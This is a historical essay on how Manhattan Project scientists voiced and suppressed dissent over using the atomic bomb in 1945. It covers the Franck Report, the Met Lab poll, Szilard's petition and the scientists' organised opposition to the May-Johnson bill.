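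The Franck Report warned that without an international agreement, the arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The shorter forecast was very nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The test still surprised many Americans. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, lists it among a "series of shocks" of late 1949 and early 1950, along with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Because of his spying, the forecast's accuracy is weaker evidence for the committee's reasoning than it looks, since the committee had assumed that Soviet scientists would retrace the work by themselves. The longer forecast was too pessimistic,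 because in 1955 the Soviet stockpile was still a small fraction of the American one.

The committee thought an agreement was possible because every country had reason to want one. Britain and France were hopelessly vulnerable, and even the Soviet Union would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. The committee saw mistrust as the only obstacle, so it mattered how the world first learned of the bomb. If the Americans built such a weapon in secret and suddenly dropped it on a city, few people would trust a later American proposal to abolish it. The military gain seemed small by comparison, since ordinary bombing would already have largely burned down Japan's main cities. The committee pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but had not used them, and that polls showed Americans opposed using gas even if it would speed victory in the Far East.

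The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan kept fighting, the United States might then use the bomb against it, perhaps after an ultimatum, but only if the United Nations and the American public approved.

If there was no real chance of an agreement, the committee argued, early use was an even worse idea. The United States should delay the start of an unavoidable race because it would be adding to its lead in the meantime, and in five or six years new processes would give it a really substantial stockpile. Even a demonstration might then be a mistake, and it would be better to let other countries guess whether the bomb worked. The committee could therefore oppose a surprise attack without trusting the Soviet Union, but its argument relied on a good deal of secrecy, which it had just said could not last.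 It partly acknowledged this problem, adding that waiting might be unwise if Congress would not pay for the work without a demonstration, or if enough information leaked out to start the race anyway.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save, and that the world would have no adequate warning about the next war if nobody used the bomb in this one. Byers calls both complaints mistaken. She is plainly right about the first, because the committee had considered that the bomb might save American lives and thought the loss of trust might outweigh that benefit. On the second, the committee meant a demonstration before the world's governments to serve as a warning, though Compton could reply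 that a crater on an empty island would not frighten people for long. *False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) blames Compton's summaries for the belief that Franck's committee, and later Szilard, opposed an atomic attack on Japan under any conditions.

Historians are not sure that Stimson ever saw the report. Rabinowitch remembered "a kind of soundproof wall": the scientists could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction.

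### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Scientific Panel, at least, did react. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation (*Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*). This was quite close to what Bohr had wanted.

The Panel reported that its colleagues disagreed about using the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted to use the bomb at once to save American lives. They thought this would also help international relations, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon. The Panel leaned towards immediate use. It could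 propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

*Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that the Panel had a different audience in mind from Franck's committee. The committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for arms control, whereas the Panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, a much harder test. Von Hippel and Yoshida work through two versions that the Panel probably discussed. An explosion over Tokyo Bay at night would reach its brightest after about 1.5 seconds and fade to a tenth of that within eight seconds. Few officials would happen to be looking, those who were might go blind, and there would be nothing to inspect afterwards. A bomb on the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would at least leave a circle of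 flattened and burnt trees three kilometres across. They think this could possibly have done as much to end the war as destroying two cities far from the capital. According to a recollection in the archive of WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, the Panel also worried that observers would have to stand so far away that the explosion would not look very impressive.

The Panel had reasonable grounds for doubting that a demonstration would end the war. The Panel answered the committee's argument about trust only by siding with people who expected the opposite effect. Von Hippel and Yoshida are themselves unsure that holding back would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

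The idea of a demonstration also had support outside Chicago. In September 1944, Bush and Conant had suggested one to Stimson, either over enemy territory or in the United States, followed by a warning to Japan. Knebel and Bailey reported this in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* in 1963, after *Look* magazine had spent two years getting the project's files cleared for release. By June 1945 Bush and Conant sat on the Interim Committee, which recommended using the bomb without warning. One member, Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, dissented from the recommendation to give no warning and later took his objections to Truman in person.

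The Panel ended by disclaiming any special competence in political, social and military problems, almost as Franck's committee had done at the start of its report. But the committee thought that people who knew of a danger hidden from the public had a duty to speak about it, while the Panel, having just recommended military use, thought scientists had no proprietary rights in the matter. A physicist who agreed with the Panel could have kept quiet for that reason rather than out of fear.

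### The Met Lab poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) writes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he took extracts from Compton's letter to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of his preferred option in an envelope, and the ballots came back to Daniels. He left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division. The 150 people who voted were about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books (2008), gives the number eligible as about 250.

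Voters chose which of five procedures for using "any new weapons" against Japan came closest to their preference, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
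| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers, and the arithmetic supports all of them. Options 2 to 5 got 127 votes, so 85 per cent wanted some other step before full military use, or no such use at all. Options 1 to 3 got 131 votes, so 87 per cent chose an option that allowed eventual full use. The 108 people (72 per cent) who chose option 2 or 3 belong to both majorities. They wanted Japan to see what the bomb could do and have another chance to surrender, but accepted full military use if that failed. Only 19 people, or 13 per cent, wanted no military use in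 this war.

The phrase "military demonstration" in option 2 makes the result even harder to interpret. Some voters may have pictured an explosion over an empty part of Japan, and others an attack on a naval base or an arms factory, with a pause before the next bomb. On the second reading, the bombing of Hiroshima comes close to option 2. Gosling seems to use the same phrase for the direct military use that the Scientific Panel preferred. If all 69 voters for option 2 meant a real attack, 92 people, or 61 per cent, favoured hitting a Japanese target with the first bomb. If they all meant a harmless display, only the 23 who chose option 1, or 15 per cent, did. The true figure could lie anywhere in that range.

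Compton took option 2 as support for using the bomb. When Washington asked for his own view on 23 July, he said that his vote was with the majority and that the bomb should be used, "but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". In fact, no option had a majority, as the most popular had 46 per cent.

The date of the poll is also doubtful. One transcription of Daniels's memo dates the staff's vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the bomb was first tested, in New Mexico on 16 July. Thursday 12 July is likelier, because it fits both the weekday and that order of events, and a 2 is easy to misread as an 8.

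### Szilard's petition

By early July Szilard had stopped expecting to change the decision. The army had suddenly forbidden telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, so he guessed that a test was near. He wanted scientists to put their moral opposition to using the bomb on Japanese cities on record while there was still time.

The first version of Szilard's petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 3 July. In it he called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities", compared the American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years before, and asked the President to rule out the bomb in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed, but others objected to the wording, so he rewrote it to win more support. A copy in *Petition from Leo Szilard and Other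 Scientists to President Harry S Truman* (Szilard, 1945) is dated 14 July, and the final version 17 July. He removed the passages on ruthlessness and wrote that America's lead brought with it an "obligation of restraint". He now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

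Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed the final version, so the softer wording brought a net gain of eleven names. Gene Dannen's published list of signers, which gives their job titles, includes Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director. About a third of the signers held junior posts, such as junior chemist, junior physicist or research assistant, at least a dozen worked in biology or health, and two were soldiers. Szilard and Nickson were the only members of Franck's seven-member committee who signed both documents, and Franck himself did not sign this one.

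Szilard sent copies of the first version of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though protesting would have put their lives and liberty at risk. The project's scientists, he added, risked only displeasing some of the people in charge.

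Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists had already formed a group to discuss the bomb and its consequences. Howard Gest, a young chemist there who signed it, later went through the papers at the National Archives. His *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* reports at least 67 Oak Ridge signatures, 67 from Chicago (three fewer than Dannen's count) and 18 on a petition dated 13 July, or about 152 in all. Small differences between counts are not surprising, because there are several typed originals and some signatures are on separate pages. The historian Peter Wyden gave 88 for Oak Ridge, which Gest could not confirm. In Wyden's account, many more people were ready to sign when the military authorities stopped the petition on the grounds that it hinted the bomb was nearly ready, and a colonel berated Wigner.

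The Oak Ridge signers endorsed a separate text with a different request, though Gest thought all the versions carried essentially the same message. They wanted the United States to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction, and to give Japan time to consider. They said nothing about publishing surrender terms, and added that their plan would make the weapon more effective in the war. Someone could sign this text and still accept the later use of the bomb on a city. Gest also found no evidence that Szilard, who started the petition, ever learned how many people at Oak Ridge had signed. If he didn't, he underestimated its support by about half.

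At Los Alamos nobody collected signatures. Szilard had appealed to his friend Edward Teller, who replied that he had decided to do nothing (Teller 1945, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*). Teller wrote that the things they were working on were so terrible that no amount of protest would save their souls. If Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, he would quit rather than protest. But he did not believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to show people that the next war would be fatal, and for this "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He did not think the scientists were entitled to a say in the bomb's use because they happened to have built it. He felt entitled only to work for lifting the secrecy, so that the public could decide.

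Decades later Teller gave a different account in an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics of that kind, and that he was ashamed of having given in. The letter doesn't mention Oppenheimer, but one of its arguments closely resembles the one Teller later attributed to him, so Oppenheimer may have supplied it. Gest cites Martin Sherwin's view that the two men had probably never disagreed on the matter. In either case, the lack of signatures is weak evidence of opinion at Los Alamos, because the staff never got the chance to sign. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it a good idea, though she believed the military had made its decision long before.

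### The petition in Washington, and Groves's case against Szilard

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army's district engineer at Oak Ridge, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison filed it as secret. By Gest's own dates, Stimson had been back from Europe since 30 July, although historians often explain the filing by saying that both he and Truman were still there.

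A War Department memo of May 1946 gives the official reasons for going no further: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the President was abroad, and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The Panel had reported that scientists disagreed, and then recommended against what most of the petitioners wanted. Apparently only a few protests reached Truman. One was a letter from O. C. Brewster, who worked on the production side of the project and told him that "this thing must not be permitted to exist".

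Nichols recommended sending the papers on to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would make it easier to keep the scientists to official channels. He also claimed that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans, and cited the votes for options 1 and 2 in the Met Lab poll. In a 1987 book he added the two votes together and wrote that 61 per cent of the scientists had favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. Gest calls this an inaccurate report of the poll. The sum is correct, but Nichols's conclusion holds only if nobody who chose option 2 had a harmless demonstration in mind.

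Nichols also wrote that Szilard had provoked "other petitions", which may have included counter-petitions in favour of using the bomb. Knebel and Bailey report that some scientists wanted to use it at once to shorten the war, but describe the bundle of petitions and statements in the files as largely opposed to unrestricted use. The three petitions Gest counted all asked for restraint. Nichols's claim of general support seems to rest mainly on the poll.

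On 4 July, the day Szilard assured his colleagues that they risked neither life nor liberty, Groves was looking for evidence against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) contains both sides of the correspondence. Groves asked Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, what Szilard had talked about when they met in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had given away secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had "rather a bee in his bonnet" about the international consequences, but that his security was good "to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss a point Cherwell raised from their old work at Oxford. Groves never brought a charge. His letter shows that he had started the search a month before the bombing of Japan, although some accounts place it afterward.

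It is less certain whether the other signers suffered. The National Archives has two undated lists of them, which Dannen places in late 1945 and late 1946. Somebody marked each name "Important" or "Not Important" and often added the date the person left the project. Dannen concludes that the army used the lists to retaliate. The inference is reasonable, but the lists do not record what happened to anyone. According to the museum's account, many signers could not get security clearances after the war and others refused weapons work on moral grounds, but it cites no cases. One counterexample is Wigner, the most eminent signer after Szilard, who directed research at the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1946 and 1947. The lists date from months after the petition, so they cannot have deterred anyone from signing it, though rumours of them may have made people more careful later.

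### Comparing the poll with the petition

At the Met Lab, 127 people voted in secret against going straight to full military use, and 70 signed a petition under their own names. The difference of 57 is not a reliable count of the dissenters who did not dare to say so openly.

The ballot and the petition covered different proposals. In his petition, Szilard called for the United States to publish its surrender terms, which the ballot did not mention. He did not ask for a demonstration, which three of the five ballot options included. Byers quotes him as saying in 1960 that a demonstration was not the real issue, because threatening violence to force a surrender was just as immoral as using it. Someone who voted for option 2 or 3 could therefore have declined to sign the petition simply because he wanted something different from Szilard.

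A different comparison gives the opposite result. In early July, 59 people signed the first version of Szilard's petition, which asked the President to rule out the bomb for the present phase of the war. In the secret ballot, only 19 voted to withhold it. By these figures, open dissent was three times as common as secret dissent, which would be very strange if fear were the main thing keeping people quiet. A more likely explanation is that some of the people who signed the petition also found option 2 or 3 acceptable.

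The two groups of people also differed. Section chiefs chose who saw the ballot, and about a third of the eligible staff did not vote. Daniels left Argonne out of the poll, but at least one Argonne physicist, David Hill, signed the petition. So did a technician and a computer (then a job title for someone who did calculations), who may not have counted as academic staff. The envelopes contained only numbers, so nobody can match the votes with the signatures.

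Some dissenters did not sign Szilard's petition. The clearest case is the five members of Franck's committee who had already put their names to a report stating their objections. Franck had also travelled to Washington twice that spring to object in person, so he was willing to speak out without a large group behind him. He and the other four may have preferred a detailed argument to a moral appeal, or thought they had done their part. Teller gave another reason in his letter, saying he doubted that scientists had any right to press the government on this question. A secret ballot might have drawn a more radical answer from someone who was afraid to sign, but it would not have made Teller agree with Szilard.

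Fear may still have kept some people from signing. Rotblat had heard colleagues at Los Alamos worry about their careers, and some at Chicago must have shared that worry. Measuring the effect of that fear would require asking the same people the same question twice, once in secret and once for signature.

The petition showed scientists more about their colleagues' views than the ballot did. Anyone handed a petition sheet could see who had signed before him, and might be more willing to add his own name. The votes went in envelopes to Daniels, who reported the totals to Compton, and Nichols passed some of them to his superiors. The full results were not published until February 1948, so an ordinary voter had no official way to learn at the time that only 23 of the 150 had chosen option 1. Friends could tell each other how they had voted, but a chemist who assumed that most of the laboratory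 wanted the bomb dropped at once could easily have gone on believing it.

### Keeping the dissent secret after Hiroshima

After the bombing, Szilard told the army that he intended to declassify the petition and publish it. Groves had it reclassified as secret. Szilard asked for a written explanation and got a three-page letter, also stamped "Secret". The officer who wrote it could only guess at Groves's reasons, but supposed readers might conclude that there had been dissension in the project and that it might have slowed the work. The petition stayed classified until 1958.

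The Franck report came out sooner, with cuts. Rabinowitch asked the army to release it in January 1946, and the *Bulletin* printed it that May. Wellerstein (2012) compared the texts in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The censor made some changes for technical reasons, such as removing references to thorium, whose world supply Groves was quietly trying to buy. The committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and the censor changed this to a thousand. Wellerstein suspects that the larger figure came too close to the idea of a hydrogen bomb. That would make sense, since a V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive and a hydrogen bomb's yield is on the scale of a million tons. Von Hippel and Yoshida were still quoting the smaller number in 2016.

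Other cuts had nothing to do with technical secrets. The censor removed the committee's central claim, that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an international agreement. He also softened a demand that the decision not be left to "military tacticians alone". He blacked out one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein recovered it only in 2014, from an original copy. In it, the committee had written that early unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

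When scientists began to speak publicly in the autumn of 1945, they could not produce any of these documents to show that their worries were older than Hiroshima. Seventy people in Chicago had signed a petition that they could not legally show to the newspapers.

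## From official restraint to open opposition, August to December 1945

The army kept the petition secret but published a good deal about the bomb itself. Truman announced the bomb on the day of the Hiroshima attack, and later in August the War Department released a report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth on the research behind it. The Smyth report gave project scientists material they could lawfully discuss and set the limits of what they could say. After Japan surrendered, Nichols wrote to Szilard that the end of the fighting had changed nothing. Scientists could repeat official statements and releases but needed clearance for anything else, and the Espionage Act still applied to them. He added that "loose talk and speculation" put the nation's future at risk and "must be controlled".

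### Two months of near silence

These rules mainly covered information. A chemist could have said in public that the world needed an agreement to prevent atomic war without revealing any secrets, although Nichols could have stretched the word "speculation" to cover such a statement. To keep opinions out of the newspapers as well, the War Department relied on a request. Szilard wrote that December that it had asked the scientists for "the greatest possible reserve". Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement, traces the request to Groves and thinks that laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. The staff would have found it easier to accept from them than from Groves, whom scientists on the project saw as an anti-intellectual authoritarian, according to Garisto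 (2021) in *December 1945*.

The staff also had reason to think that their silence would do no harm. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence, the four members of the Scientific Panel, were advising the government on atomic policy, and many scientists assumed that the four were representing them while officials drafted a law. In October, Herbert Anderson recalled that the four had asked the staff to have faith in them and leave the legislation alone. A physicist worried about an arms race could reasonably keep quiet, since Oppenheimer could write to the Secretary of War and a junior scientist's letter to a newspaper might only embarrass him. This kind of silence depends more on trust than on fear, and it lasts as long as people believe that insiders are making their case for them.

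The insiders did pass some of it on. In July, Bush and Conant had urged the Interim Committee to offer Russia a scientific exchange through the United Nations, as a first step towards international control. On 17 August Oppenheimer wrote to the Secretary of War. He also sent word through George Harrison that the scientists would rather not work on the "superbomb", later called the hydrogen bomb, unless the government ordered them to on grounds of national policy. Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, was unmoved, according to Gregg Herken's archival notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb* ("Notes for Chapter Eight"). These exchanges were confidential, so the staff could not easily tell how little their leaders were achieving.

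### The laboratories organise

The scientists spent these two months organising. At Los Alamos, where nobody had collected signatures in July, they started within days of the Japanese surrender. Schletter's *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* includes parts of the letters and unpublished memoirs of her father, William Higinbotham, who ran an electronics group there. During the war Higinbotham had sat in Oppenheimer's living room a few times while Bohr talked about controlling atomic energy, but Bohr spoke too softly to follow, and Higinbotham thought the subject confusing and not very important.

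Higinbotham changed his mind when he watched the test of 16 July from 18 miles away. On the bus back he passed round a bottle of scotch, and nobody spoke. He could not sleep that night. The best air defences in Europe had shot down about a tenth of the attacking bombers, and he realised that this rate would not save a city from bombs like the one he had just seen. After the war he wrote to his mother that he was "not a bit proud of the job we have done". If his memory is right, his private concern began three weeks before Hiroshima, but he still did not intend to take a leading part in acting on it.

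The public reaction to Hiroshima discouraged Higinbotham and his friends. Groves was saying that the Soviet Union would need fifteen years to build a bomb, and congressmen were telling scientists to design a defence. Groups began meeting in Higinbotham's office in the evenings, and they were starting to hear from scientists who were organising at Oak Ridge and Chicago. On 20 August about sixty people agreed to form an association and discussed whether it should deal with scientists' welfare as well as the social effects of atomic energy. On 23 August a committee of nine invited every scientist and engineer at Los Alamos to a larger meeting, pointing out that other people were already making recommendations about the future of the project.

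About 500 people came to the meeting on 30 August and overwhelmingly approved a motion by Joseph Keller to form the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. In the motion they claimed that their knowledge gave scientists "special social responsibilities beyond their obligations as individual citizens". Franck's committee had argued something close to this in June, while the Scientific Panel had told Stimson the opposite. Higinbotham remembered hardly any discussion of the bomb's implications at Los Alamos during the war, although Robert Wilson had called a meeting on the subject. After 30 August, everyone at the laboratory had reason to know that the subject interested many of their colleagues. Wilson joined the association's first executive committee, as did Victor Weisskopf, who in 1939 had cabled Joliot's team to ask for secrecy.

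The association drafted a statement for the President and the public. Its main points were that there was no secret to keep, because scientists anywhere could now work out how to make a bomb; that no defence could prevent terrible destruction; and that the world therefore needed international control. Teller accepted the first two but not the third, which he called a political conclusion, not a technical one. Szilard's answer, as Higinbotham later heard it, was that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are. The other scientists sided with Szilard, and Garisto quotes the resulting slogan, "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!"

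In a longer version, the Los Alamos scientists wrote that other countries could have the bomb within a few years, and that a country facing attack might have to abandon its cities. They argued that an arms race would hold back peaceful research, but that an international authority could control the bomb without doing so. Much of this was also in the Franck report, which was still secret. The two groups may have reached the same conclusions independently, but by August the arguments could easily have reached Los Alamos from Chicago by word of mouth.

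The members at the largest laboratory meeting of the summer elected Higinbotham chairman, to his great surprise. He thought they chose him because they trusted him and he was good at finding positions that people could agree on, although he was not a Nobel laureate and did not have strong beliefs, as Szilard did. In Granovetter's terms, he was plainly not an instigator.

The association at Oak Ridge is harder to date. Howard Gest writes in his history of the Szilard petition for Indiana University that scientists at the Clinton Laboratories there formed one in 1944 or early 1945 to discuss atomic bombs and peaceful uses of atomic energy. Drueding writes that the organisations at most of the laboratories were founded after Hiroshima, though she agrees that people at Clinton had been worrying about the problem for years. A wartime discussion group probably became a political association once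 its members could meet openly. Its size is also uncertain, but one petition from Clinton reportedly had more than a hundred names.

People who had dissented during the war formed the core of the new Atomic Scientists of Chicago. The University of Chicago Library (2007) lists Franck, Szilard and Seaborg among the group's members, along with Farrington Daniels, who had run the Met Lab poll, and John Simpson, who in 1944 had not known that his seniors shared his worries. According to the Nuclear Museum, Simpson and Rabinowitch set up what became the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September.

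Scientists in Chicago were also the first to break the public silence. Time's *Heads Up*, from October 1945, describes a "gathering revolt" of scientists and quotes a statement by the Chicago group, whose members were still under army security rules. They kept within those rules by citing the army's own publication, the Smyth report. The greatest secret, they wrote, had been that a bomb could be made at all. The report had then revealed the routes to making one, and trained staff elsewhere could follow any of them and have bombs in two to five years. Time reported this alongside Truman's message to Congress of 3 October and did not mention the May-Johnson bill, which the President was sending to Congress that week. The Chicago scientists may well have started speaking publicly before they had read the bill.

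### The May-Johnson bill

Work on the bill had begun before anyone outside the project knew there was anything to legislate about. General Kenneth Royall, an assistant to the Under Secretary of War, and William Marbury, a private attorney whom the War Department consulted, were its main drafters. Two army lieutenants had already spent time in New York gathering material. The Interim Committee's notes show that its members reviewed the Royall-Marbury draft that summer. This history makes the bill look more like a wartime plan that nobody rethought than a hasty product of the weeks after the war, as Drueding calls it.

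On 3 October Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the atomic energy bill, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. His message was closer to the scientists' views than the bill was. He told Congress that scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory was already widely known, and that foreign research could catch up in time. He also proposed immediate talks on international control, while the bill did not provide for any international agreement.

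Accounts differ on whether the rest of the government had approved the May-Johnson bill. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* says the affected agencies approved it before Truman acted. National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says many people were surprised to learn that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had approved it.

The bill would have set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy administrator. The President could remove these officials at any time in the "national interest". They could be military officers but did not have to be. The commission would take custody of all ores, plants, stocks, patents, contracts and technical information, and any other rights it judged relevant. It would have complete authority over research involving fission or the transmutation of elements, however small the scale, so it could have controlled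 a good deal of ordinary university physics. It was also to encourage research in universities and hospitals, but the bill did not specify how.

The commission could also declare information secret at its source. Drueding gives the penalty for breaking its security rules as up to ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000, or thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to harm the United States. Atomic Archive also gives ten years and $100,000, but Garisto gives the fine as $10,000, and the National WWII Museum gives the prison term as five years. The penalties in all four accounts are much harsher than the reprimand usually given for loose talk on the project during the war.

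Scientists objected to the secrecy, but Drueding thinks the bill's omissions alarmed them more. Since August they had mostly been discussing how to prevent an arms race, and now the War Department seemed to assume that one had started. Howard Curtis, a physicist in the Oak Ridge association, said that a scientist in another country would read the bill and conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". Szilard thought it pointless to discuss the machinery of control when some people wanted power plants and others wanted bombs to "blast the hell out of Russia before Russia blasts the hell out of us".

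The associations in Chicago and Oak Ridge also objected on democratic grounds. They wrote that the commission and its administrator answered to nobody, and that secrecy rules could hide the decisions outsiders might want to criticise. Voters could not judge a policy that its administrators could classify. This argument is better than the claim that the army was seizing control, which the text of the bill only partly supports. Drueding does not think the bill was an overt grab for power. The drafters had left almost everything to the discretion of whoever was appointed, and people who had spent three years under Groves had some idea who that might be.

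### One day of hearings

May held a hearing of the House Military Affairs Committee on 9 October and closed it the same day. The witnesses were Groves, Bush, Conant and Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War. They argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Bush, who in 1944 had hoped for Russian participation, now said that in a "nationalistic world" every nation would try to catch up in atomic energy, and that present conditions called for a strong United States.

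No critic had testified at the one-day hearing. Szilard, Urey and Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos in 1943 over its secrecy rules, called it a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". All three had established reputations and had spoken up before. None sat on the Scientific Panel, so they had no access to lose by protesting.

Around the same day, Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago, and that evening the Atomic Scientists of Chicago met to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, who had held back his thesis at Szilard's urging in 1940, was visiting from Los Alamos. He wrote to Higinbotham that people at the Met Lab expected the administrator to be an army man and his deputy a navy man, with the part-time commissioners leaving most of the work to them. He confessed that his confidence in Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi was "shaken". He believed that "these worthy men were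 duped" and had never had a chance to see the bill.

Anderson's letter shows how the scientists' earlier silence could end without their becoming braver. He and others had stayed out of politics because they trusted the four to handle it. If the four had missed something this serious, that reason no longer held, whatever excuse Anderson made for them. Through the letter, the chairman of the Los Alamos association also learned what the Chicago scientists thought, only hours or days after they had reached their view.

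Anderson's generous excuse for the four may have been right. According to a rumour at the time, Groves had described the bill to the Panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control. Nobody has substantiated this, but Drueding thinks it fits how the Panel's members behaved afterwards. On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release that called the bill the result of "well-informed and experienced consideration" and asked for quick action to avoid holding up work. They seem to have meant it to calm people until the Panel could meet the following week, but many scientists took it as an insult.

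The following week Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, except that "you could do almost anything under that bill". He said a wise commission would have great freedom under it, but he did not know whether the commission would be wise. Although he had just vouched for the care taken in drafting the bill, his testimony suggests that he had not studied it closely and supported it because he wanted some law quickly. In a 1954 letter (Oppenheimer (1954), in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*), he similarly wrote that he had testified at Patterson's request and had endorsed the bill as an interim means of getting atomic energy out of its wartime administration without delay. He was defending his loyalty when he wrote this, so he had reason to stress that he had helped the War Department, but even Time noticed in 1945 that his support was half-hearted.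 It reported that he told Congress some enforced secrecy was necessary but total control should not become the "pattern for the future".

Compton had not signed the telegram. He disliked the security provisions and regretted that the bill had so little about the benefits of atomic energy. But he did not much like the protests either, and in early October he complained to his brother that some of "our scientific boys" had confused matters by taking their views to congressmen. If activists had to speak on political questions, he wanted them to make clear that they were doing so as citizens and not as scientists, a distinction that the Los Alamos motion had rejected in August. Alice Kimball Smith, whom Drueding quotes, thought this line was hard to draw in practice. But she also thought that if scientists drew no line, the public might lose respect for science when the "scientific facts" seemed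 to lead different scientists to opposite conclusions.

The protests led the House Military Affairs Committee to give the scientists a second day of hearings, on 18 October. *Atomic energy* (1945), the printed record, covers both that day and the first hearing on 9 October. Szilard and Anderson testified at the second hearing that the bill was too strict and would drive young scientists out of the field. Szilard also gave the committee a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations, and Compton set out his objections. Oppenheimer again supported the bill, with an amendment to ensure that the new commission did not hold up research. He argued that passing it quickly would give the United States a base for international negotiations.

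### Who moved first

Within days of the Chicago meeting, every existing association was debating the bill. Garisto describes telegrams going from Chicago to Los Alamos and telephone calls from Oak Ridge to New York. A few months earlier, the army had forbidden calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

Chicago took a position first and Oak Ridge had joined it by 18 October, but Los Alamos hesitated. On 16 October Higinbotham wrote to the Chicago group that his members were discussing the bill "for all we are worth" but that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet". Oppenheimer had told them that he and the rest of the Panel were working to improve the bill, and that public opposition from Los Alamos would do more harm than good. According to Drueding, he kept telephoning and telegraphing to quiet them. Although Los Alamos had held a mass meeting on international control six weeks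 before the bill reached Chicago, it was slower than Chicago to publicly oppose Oppenheimer, its former director.

Drueding attributes the difference to wartime experience. Scientists at Chicago and Clinton had worked under strict compartmentalization and came out of the war suspicious of the military. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had won scientists the right to discuss their work with each other, so they had suffered less from the army's rules and were readier to believe him. This is plausible, but other differences between the sites would have had the same effect. Oppenheimer had hired many of the Los Alamos scientists and led them to success, and he had no comparable standing in Chicago. Chicago also had Szilard, a copy of the bill, and a group that had been dissenting since June. Anderson is hard to fit into any explanation based on laboratories, because he came from Los Alamos and was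 among the first to lose faith, though he had also worked in Chicago and heard about the bill there.

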